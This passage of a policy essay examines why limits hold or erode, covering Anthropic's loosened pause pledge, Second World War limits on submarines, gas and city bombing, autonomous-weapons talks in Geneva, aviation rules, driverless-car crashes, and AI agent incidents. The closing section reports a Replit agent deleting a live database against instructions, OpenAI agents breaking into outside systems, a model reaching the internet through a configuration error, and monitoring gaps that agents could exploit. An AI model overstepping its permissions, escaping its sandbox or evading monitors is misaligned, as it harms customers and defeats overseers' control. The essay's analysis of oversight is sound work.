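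The reasoning is that if one careful company stops while others go on, the most powerful systems will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition depends on how close rivals are, not on what they do, so a competitor with excellent safeguards could still release Anthropic from pausing by being close behind. In a tight race nobody has a significant lead, so the promise to pause would lapse when the model by Armstrong and his colleagues predicts that safety will be lowest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

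This is the clearest case of a company rewriting a limit because of its rivals, since the rule itself refers to them. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected that others wouldn't stop, but the case doesn't show that any one company's act caused the change. Anthropic may still stop under the weaker promise, since both it and OpenAI paused some training later in 2026 after accidents with their own agents.

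Anthropic loosened this promise three days before Trump cut it off for refusing to loosen its limits on military use. It may have treated these commitments differently because of how much it could lose by keeping each one. By refusing two military uses, the company lost a customer and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in business, but it still raised 81.3 billion dollars when it went public in November. If it had paused alone, it could have lost its place among the leading developers, and how far it fell behind would have depended on how fast the others moved.

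## Limits that held and limits that broke

Anthropic judges its own lead, so outsiders could not easily show that it had broken its new promise on pausing. Armies at war have the same difficulty checking each other's promises, and more reason to cheat. Between such parties, a limit is likely to last only if it is stable, meaning that no party gains by breaking it, given what the others do and can find out. In the Second World War, the same armed forces faced limits on submarines, poison gas and the bombing of cities at almost the same time, and only the limit on gas mostly held.

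### What makes a limit hold

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining, asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was a good choice only because each person expected the other to think of it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such a solution a focal point, and he thought enemies who can't negotiate find limits in the same way.

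Gas was one of his main examples. *Arms and Influence* (1966) lists rules that two armies might have adopted, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence. Some of these rules might have made sense, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the one rule both would think of. Limited use of gas also has no natural stopping point. An army that has gassed a trench has no obvious reason to spare the supply depot behind it or, after that, the town where the depot stands.

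A clear line is one condition for a stable limit. Writers on arms control usually add that the other side must be able to detect a breach and respond painfully. A limit is also much easier to keep if the armed forces don't particularly want the weapon. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives an overlapping list, in which a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it seems and how many states have to cooperate. In the two-sided game, a quick and painful response reduces what one side gains by widening its limits alone, and a force with no use for the weapon expects little gain anyway.

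### Submarines

After German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, the naval powers wrote a rule against it. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near. Germany accepted the protocol that year.

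Following the rule took away most of what made a submarine useful. The submarine had to surface, where a freighter with one gun could sink it, and it had no room for a captured crew.

Hitler at first ordered his navy to obey the limits on submarine attacks. Hours after Britain declared war in September 1939, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner Athenia, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and killed more than a hundred people. Berlin denied responsibility and told its captains to spare passenger ships, but then loosened their orders in stages. By mid-October they could attack ships that used their radios when stopped, ships that sailed without lights near Britain, and finally any enemy merchant ship except a liner. In August 1940 Germany declared a zone around Britain in which it would sink ships on sight.

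Germany could cite a British measure to justify most of these steps. Britain had armed many merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. A freighter that did so was arguably taking part in the fighting, so the line between a merchant ship and a warship was less clear at sea than in the protocol.

The United States dropped the submarine rule all at once. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order cited no Japanese breach of the rule. The naval historian Joel Holwitt argues in *"Execute against Japan"* (2009) that senior officers had decided on this before the war began. Japan depended on imported oil and raw materials, and American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost. The Nuremberg judges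 found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had broken the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on that breach, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific from its first day at war.

### Gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but states could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. All the main powers in Europe kept stocks. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray the beaches with mustard gas if the Germans landed. In 1944 Churchill asked his military planners to consider gassing German cities, but they advised against it because they doubted gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate with gas.

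In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, which the Allies were keeping for retaliation. The gas killed dozens of sailors and an unknown number of townspeople. The release could easily have been mistaken for a German gas attack, or taken as proof that the Allies were about to start one, but neither side used gas in response.

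Scruples don't explain this restraint very well, since the German state was murdering people by the million in gas chambers. Gas was also common in wars where the victims could not retaliate in kind, as when Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 and Japan used it in China.

### Cities

The limit on bombing cities was the vaguest of the three. No treaty on air war was in force, because states never ratified the rules a commission of lawyers drafted at The Hague in 1923. On the first day of the war President Roosevelt asked the warring states not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, although German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns. All three governments understood that they could still attack military targets, and in 1940 a railway yard or an arms factory usually stood among houses.

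The limit then gave way in steps. German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and the next day the British cabinet allowed raids on oil plants and railways in the Ruhr. On the night of 24 August German crews dropped bombs on central London, apparently by mistake. The Royal Air Force (RAF) bombed Berlin the following night, and on 7 September Germany began its mass raids on London.

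British crews could not have kept to military targets at night even if they had tried. The Butt Report of August 1941, a government study of their photographs, found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it, an area of 79 square miles. Six months later, a new directive brought the declared limit into line with existing practice by telling Bomber Command to aim at the morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers.

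| | Clear line? | Visible breach? | Reply that hurts? | Did the forces want the weapon? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules | On paper, but armed merchant ships blurred it | Yes | Little, since Germany had few merchant ships left at sea | The German navy did; the Royal Navy much less | Germany loosened them in steps; the United States dropped them in a day |
| Gas | Yes | Yes | Yes, on both sides | Hardly | Held between the main powers in Europe |
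| Bombing of cities | No | Yes, but a mistake looked like a decision | Yes, on both sides | The RAF did; the German air force less | Gave way in steps from 1940 to 1942 |

The other side could see a breach in all three cases, so visibility can't explain why only one limit held. Fear of reprisal didn't protect the cities. It may have delayed the first raids, but after a mistake it became a reason to strike back. The clarity of the limit and the armed forces' reluctance both fit the outcomes better, though three cases are too few to separate their effects.

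### Legro's explanation

Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, compared British and German conduct in these three cases in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He weighed strategic advantage, and treaties and shared norms, against his own explanation, the organisational culture of the armed services. By this he meant the beliefs about how to fight that a service builds into its plans, training and equipment before a war.

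Military culture explains better than treaties why some limits held and others broke. The submarine rule was the most specific, and nearly fifty states had accepted it by 1939, but it broke first. Germany's submarine arm had planned around sinking merchant ships, while the Royal Navy focused on battleships and was slow to use its own submarines against merchant ships. The RAF had justified its independence since the 1920s by the promise of long-range bombing, while the German air force was built largely around supporting the army. Germany therefore pushed hardest against the limits at sea, and Britain against those in the air. Neither army had a place for gas in its plans. The Germans wanted to advance quickly, and gas slows an attacker who has to cross contaminated ground in a mask.

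Legro had earlier used the same idea, in a 1994 article on inadvertent escalation, to explain why accidents had such different effects. He found that a breach was likely to spread if the military service involved already wanted to fight that way. The explosion of a ship carrying mustard gas at Bari did not lead to chemical warfare, whereas a few stray bombs on London helped to start a bombing campaign.

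Critics can reasonably object that culture may be an effect of the treaty rather than a competing explanation. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traces how gas came to be seen as an illegitimate weapon, and argues that the stigma helped keep armies from making it a normal part of warfare. If so, the ban had much of its effect before 1939, and someone studying wartime decisions would wrongly credit the generals with it.

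Military advantage also explains a good deal. Submarines were worth more to Germany because Britain depended on imports by sea and Germany did not. After the fall of France, bombing was almost the only way Britain could hit Germany. The American submarine force fits Legro's theory badly, because it had trained mainly to attack warships but attacked merchant ships from the first day of its war. His book covers only Britain and Germany, but a theory of military culture should apply to other countries too.

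James Morrow, another political scientist, thinks treaties matter more. In a 2007 study of twentieth-century wars, he found that each side's compliance with the laws of war tended to follow the other's, and that the link was stronger if both had ratified the relevant treaty. That fits the gas case, where Britain and Germany were both parties to the treaty and each expected the other to retaliate.

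Despite these objections, Legro's explanation is probably still part of the answer. A treaty helped most where the armed forces had little use for the weapon anyway, and least where a service had based its future on it. This makes the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command more worrying than any single sentence in a directive.

### Limits that move by degrees

Most proposed limits on autonomous weapons are quantities. Several appear in *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft by the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva. Under the draft, states were to limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. The draft gave no figures.

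None of these quantities has a natural limit. If thirty minutes is acceptable, it is hard to say why thirty-five is not. Suppose two armies each let their munitions search an area of 100 square kilometres, and each can estimate the other's area only to within 30 per cent. Either can search 130 without being caught. If the other notices a general drift and accepts 130 as normal, the next step is 169. After five such rounds the area is about 371 square kilometres, though neither army has taken a step that the other could prove.

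Even an arbitrary number can still become a focal point once it is written down. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The 500-kilometre threshold was arbitrary, but it lasted for about three decades, with inspectors on both sides for the first part of that period. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a missile that violated it, which Russia denied. The two governments argued over how far that missile could fly, and never really over whether 500 was the right number.

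A patrol area is harder to check than a missile's range because it is a software setting. An engineer can change it an hour before launch and change it back afterwards.

### Who approved the strike?

"A human approves each strike" is a less sharp limit in practice than it looks. A strike either has an approval or lacks one, but approval covers both a Ukrainian pilot who may mark a tank two kilometres before impact and Israeli officers who reportedly gave some targets about 20 seconds. Still, it is a limit that two enemies could both think of, much like "no gas".

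The weakness of a rule requiring human approval of targets is that a breach can be invisible. Soldiers can smell gas or see its effects within minutes, but a drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as one with a pilot. Wreckage sometimes reveals a breach. Some Russian V2U drones carried no communications hardware, so nobody could have approved anything in flight. But an army could hide such a breach by leaving the radio in.

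In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check that a human operator ordered each attack. The armed force would record what the operator saw and the operator giving the order. A computer would turn the recording into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The force would keep the recording secret and deposit only the hash with an international body. If someone later questioned a strike, inspectors could ask for the recording and recompute the hash. The force could not invent an approval afterwards, because the hashes would not match.

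Inspectors would need to check only a small number of strikes, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If 5 per cent of strikes had no approval, checking 59 at random would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unapproved strike. If 1 per cent had no approval, they would need to check 299. Ukraine was building more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024, so even 299 would be a very small sample.

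Picking strikes at random is the difficult part, because a force could leave its unapproved strikes out of the log. Inspectors would have to start from wreckage or craters and ask for the matching record, which few armies would allow during a war. The recording also shows only that someone gave an order, so the 20-second approvals in Gaza would pass inspection.

States have been wary of opening up their software. At the end of the expert group's last session in September 2026, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey also denied that references to human control require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use.

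The threat to reply in kind may also deter the use of autonomous drones less than it deterred the use of gas. Answering gas with gas made the war worse for both sides, and both preferred a war without it. An army that answers autonomous drones with its own may be doing what its officers already wanted. An effective reply would have to be something else, such as sanctions or the loss of a supplier's chips, and those require proof that would convince outsiders.

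### Nuclear weapons

The limit on autonomy in nuclear weapons has the best prospects of holding. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

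Yet the same governments have resisted a UN text on the subject. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted no. The resolution covers much more than the decision to fire, including the systems that carry messages and warnings, which may be why three countries that had made the promise themselves voted against it.

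"No machine decides on nuclear use" is a clear line, but nobody can inspect another state's command system, and a breach would become visible only when it was too late to matter. If the line holds, it will be because commanders don't want to cross it. There is some evidence of this reluctance in *The Dead Hand* (2009), where the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system to retaliate if a first strike had killed the leadership. They rejected it and built Perimeter, which left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker.

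The line is also unclear in places. Software could warn a president of incoming missiles, recommend a response and leave four minutes to accept it. A person would still decide, but with very little time or independent information. The American promise addresses this better than the one Biden and Xi made, because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

### Attacks on people

The clearest limit proposed for conventional weapons is a ban on autonomous attacks against people. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for it. (The CCW is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.) States could not develop or use a system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase comes from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

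The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law. The law protects civilians and also soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, and software would have to recognise them all. The ICRC also warns that if states develop such weapons, armed groups and criminals might get them, and police might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

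Its other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets because of how an army uses them. A civilian bus is one while it carries troops, but it may be back on its normal route by the time a munition finds it. A tank's military nature does not change with its use. A limit based on an object's nature is therefore less likely to be wrong when the surroundings change, which is one way an envelope widens unnoticed.

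The draft that states considered in August 2026 included neither proposal. The December 2025 draft had included a request that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would also have ruled out aiming at people, but the request had been removed by the summer.

A ban on attacking people is fairly clear, though an army would have to decide whether it covers a soldier on a motorcycle. Investigators could sometimes detect a breach by reading the list of objects that a drone's software was trained to find, as they could with the drones from the Zaporizhzhia raid. Finding "person" on such a list would be strong evidence of a breach, though encryption would hide the list.

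Military demand is a bigger obstacle to limits on autonomous weapons. Infantry moving in twos and threes are among the most common targets on the Ukrainian front, and an army short of drone pilots would like drones that find them on their own. Demand also weakened the ban on anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all moved to leave, citing the threat from Russia. The ban was as clear as before, but these countries wanted to be able to use mines again.

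### What states agreed in Geneva

The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. The consensus rule prevented agreement on new law at the 2021 review conference, where about 40 countries wanted it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel. Two years later the states told the expert group to write "elements of an instrument" without saying what kind of instrument.

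The group adopted its report by consensus at the start of September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system counts if it can choose its own targets from a class, such as tanks, but not if it attacks a specific group that people have identified, such as one particular formation. This is close to the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

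Defining weapons by capability makes verification easier, because inspectors could examine a captured munition to see what it can do without having to prove which mode the crew had chosen. But the definition bans nothing by itself, and it will cover some weapons that crews have operated for decades.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. In the last days of the talks, the text lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The final version refers only to the law of armed conflict instead of international law as a whole, which leaves out human rights law. The draft had asked for "human judgement and control", and the final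 wording became "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph on systems that can't be used lawfully. In an earlier version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring such systems. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties, so he left the paragraph for possible later negotiations.

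By then, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them were voting members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its voting membership. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution with the support of 163 states. Anews reports that the ICRC describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee's first such resolution, in 2023, had almost the same support, passing 164 to 5, but it only asked the secretary-general for a report.

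The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week.

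The compromise gives the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and then recommend what legal form it should take (Anews). The conference president said the states settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it watered down.

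### Why some states object

According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions. It holds that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that they can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The claim about reducing harm could be right for some weapons, but Russia offered no evidence for it. If each state defines control for itself, there is no common limit that one state could accuse another of breaching.

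In 2025 the United States argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that states read in different ways, and not a requirement of the law of armed conflict, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. It wanted the experts to spell out what existing law requires and which practical measures help. The objection has some merit, because a phrase that every state reads differently makes a poor focal point. But the practical measures included the limits on time, area and target types, and Washington sought flexibility on the text as well, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports. In September it asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings and technical subgroups.

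India argued that states live in different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back research. It supported more deliberation. Turkey went further and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Ukraine, which has more to lose from a limit than almost any other country, was among those that backed or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua, citing The Guardian. That is roughly the position a country would take if it wanted limits on both its own army and its opponent's, and didn't trust itself to keep to a limit alone.

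The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for mines and cluster munitions. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against this because it would split the rules, and Russia called it counterproductive. A treaty without Russia, Israel and the United States would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons. It could still make officers elsewhere reluctant to plan around them, as Price thinks the ban on gas did. That would work best if the treaty came before many armies had built units for these weapons, but the experts' recommendation is not due until 2028.

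Some gaps in the agreed text bear directly on envelope creep. France said the missing pieces included legal review of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, both of which the December draft had covered. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications, and hoped to return to the subject. For now, when a government widens a weapon's envelope through a software update, only its own rules determine whether the weapon needs another review.

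## Testing before widening, and narrowing after failure

The expert group in Geneva ran out of time to agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review. Civil aviation settled a similar question forty years ago. American rules barred two-engined airliners from routes more than 60 minutes' flying time from a suitable airport, in case an engine failed. The rule doesn't concern autonomy, since pilots fly these aircraft, but it works like a limit on area and time. Airlines had strong reasons to want it loosened.

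### Sixty minutes to almost anywhere

In 1980 a Boeing director asked the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, for an exemption from the rule restricting twin-engined airliners on long routes over water. The FAA head replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly those routes. But twins could save airlines a lot of money on fuel. On TWA's route from Boston to Paris, a Boeing 767 burned about 3,200 kilograms less fuel an hour than a three-engined Lockheed. Jet engines were also far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s, when the rule began.

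In 1985 the FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, which opened the North Atlantic to them (Chiles, *ETOPS Redefined*, 2007). Permission depended on the service record. An aircraft and engine type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, and a year of reliable flying at 120 minutes before it could go to 180 (Federal Register, 2003). The current FAA standard for 120 minutes allows at most 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours. For 180 minutes the required rate was 0.02, and by the time the Boeing 777 had permission for 207 minutes, the fleet was achieving 0.01, Defense Daily reported.

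At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 engine-hours include about 12 shutdowns. Those 12 events are a better basis for a decision than a clean record, because they narrow the true rate to between about half and 1.8 times the observed rate. A shutdown is also a near miss, since the aircraft lands on its other engine. The FAA could therefore measure the danger without waiting for a crash, whereas NASA's managers cited the safe return of earlier shuttles.

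The steps were also stricter than they look, because the FAA let twins fly 50 per cent further from an airport but required engines good enough to cut the risk of losing both by about three quarters. If *f* is the chance that an engine shuts down in an hour, the chance that one of the two shuts down on an eight-hour flight is about 16*f*, and the chance that the other then fails during a diversion of *T* hours is *Tf*. The risk of losing both is therefore about 16*Tf*², which is one flight in 12.5 million at 120 minutes with the 0.05 rate and one in 52 million at 180 minutes with the 0.02 rate.

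This holds only if the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both, or a tank that runs dry, can stop both. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus with a fuel leak lost both engines over the Atlantic and glided to the Azores, where all 306 people aboard survived. The FAA's (2007) final rule for long flights therefore covers fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure as well as engine failure.

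Commercial pressure changed what the FAA accepted as evidence. Boeing did not want to sell its new 777 as a short-range aircraft for years while the fleet built up hours, and in 1994 the FAA wrote special conditions that let tests replace much of the service record. Boeing's tests included eight three-hour flights on one engine. The 777 entered service in 1995 with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. The FAA made the change openly, and the tests covered the situation the limit was meant to address, though a sceptic could still call it the start of creep. In 2007 the FAA let approved twin-engine aircraft fly between virtually any two points on earth, according to Boeing (2015). The same rule also applied similar requirements, for the first time, to passenger aircraft with three or four engines flying beyond 180 minutes.

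Regulators have also lowered the limit. In April 2018 the FAA cut it from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with one type of Rolls-Royce engine. Certain compressor blades could vibrate and crack at high thrust, and if one engine failed, the other would have to run at high thrust for hours. No 787 had crashed. Airlines rerouted flights at their own expense, and the lower limit applied to each aircraft until it had redesigned parts.

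### One driver instead of two

No American regulator requires a driverless car to reach a set failure rate before the company operating it removes the human driver. Uber made a smaller change in October 2017, cutting the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber had encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its safety rules, but after the change there was no colleague in the car to report violations.

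On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the label changed. It was not designed to handle a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its self-driving software was in control, and the operator was looking at her phone.

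The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak oversight of its operators, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors. Uber could have checked the camera footage but couldn't show investigators that it ever had. It had no formal safety plan either, according to Fortune (2019). An earlier record of test driving with two people aboard would have been poor evidence for the change anyway because, as with the invented airfield gun, it measured the software and both people together.

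Uber stopped its road tests immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test eight days later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, after nine months, with two people in each car, a limit of 25 miles an hour, and only in daylight and dry weather. It told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 70 metres in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 without returning to the envelope of early 2018.

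### Seventy-five days in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed a regulator's permission to expand its driverless service. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars kept getting in the way of fire engines. A week after the vote, a Cruise car hit a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet.

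On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic for safety. The car pulled over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the commission's vote. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened, and Cruise's later legal settlements largely supported this. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days, never got the permits back, and closed as a robotaxi business after General Motors ended its funding in December 2024. Waymo kept its permission, so San Francisco still had robotaxis, which probably made the suspension easier to impose and to keep.

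### Waymo and Tesla now

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began service in three more cities in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October it was adding that area within a week. Waymo opens a new city to its own employees before the public. As evidence, the company cites more than 220 million miles with no human driver and up to 94 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers have, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*.

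"Up to" presumably refers to the best category of crash. Even so, at the average American death rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have killed two or three people over 220 million miles, so the record is long enough to compare injuries, though barely deaths. The record is less useful for judging Denver. RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports that Waymo is starting there with a new minivan that runs its sixth-generation system, and that it chose the city partly for the snow. Older cars in warmer places presumably drove most of those miles. Some Waymo cars have driven into flooded roads, so unusual weather is a real gap. The months of mapping and the employees-only phase do test the new conditions, but Waymo decides what counts as passing.

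Tesla's evidence is much thinner. It started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human observer in each front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). By September 2026 it offered rides without anyone in front in six cities. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tesla also began carrying passengers that month in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, and that the federal road safety regulator said a day later it was evaluating the rollout. The FAA would have wanted to do its evaluation before the rollout began.

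Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be roughly one injury per million miles, a distance a typical American driver covers in about 75 years. That would be a fair result if the miles resembled the ones Tesla wants to add. But AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) notes that the figure excludes miles with a safety monitor aboard, and that none of the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla has reported happened on a highway. The median speed before those crashes was one mile an hour. The little public information about Cybercabs on highways comes from test cars with a driver, one of which hit another car at 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld the description of that crash as confidential.

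It is also somewhat unclear what the record measures. *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (UA.News, 2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that a remote operator had taken control in five crashes and that Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators do this. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff only advise the software. Tesla's crash reports nearly doubled from 22 in July, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from the critic's newsletter Motorhead, argues that crashes are growing faster than miles. Most were scrapes, so this doesn't prove danger, but nothing Tesla has published would justify airport trips by freeway.

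### Agents that reached too far

Software companies can narrow an envelope faster than car companies because they only have to change the software. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose product builds apps from plain-language instructions, deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. Within days of his public complaint, Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company was separating test databases from live ones, improving its backups, and adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

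In September Replit released a new agent that, according to the company, could work alone for up to 200 minutes, ten times as long as the previous one, but no longer had easy access to live data. Whether this made the envelope wider overall depends on the task, but it was much better than restoring the old envelope, because the lack of a barrier between the agent and live data had turned a mistake into a loss.

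OpenAI had a more serious problem in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then restored its research work one workload at a time. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, on the latest models meant for release. It delayed the largest run until 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown.

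OpenAI introduced new monitoring with the restart and estimates that it uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. When the system flags something serious during research, the alert may take up to 30 minutes to arrive. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the work. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, so for research runs this is closer to a quick investigation than to a human on the loop. Fortune (2026) quoted experts who put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at 4 to 15 million dollars, and the delays presumably cost OpenAI more.

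To show that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was safer, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong and included nearby systems that a model could attack instead of doing its job. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the previous model, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs there, and even a hundred clean runs would allow a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The test was reasonable evidence about Astra and the kind of failure OpenAI had just seen.

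In September a different research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and most other use of its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, and disclosed this on 23 October (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access for frontier training, so this part of the envelope is narrower than it was in the summer.

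A test that finds holes is better evidence than one that finds none, because it shows that the testers could find them. But OpenAI concluded only that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take some effort. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI wanted to end the pause in training, and it also judged when it was safe to do so.

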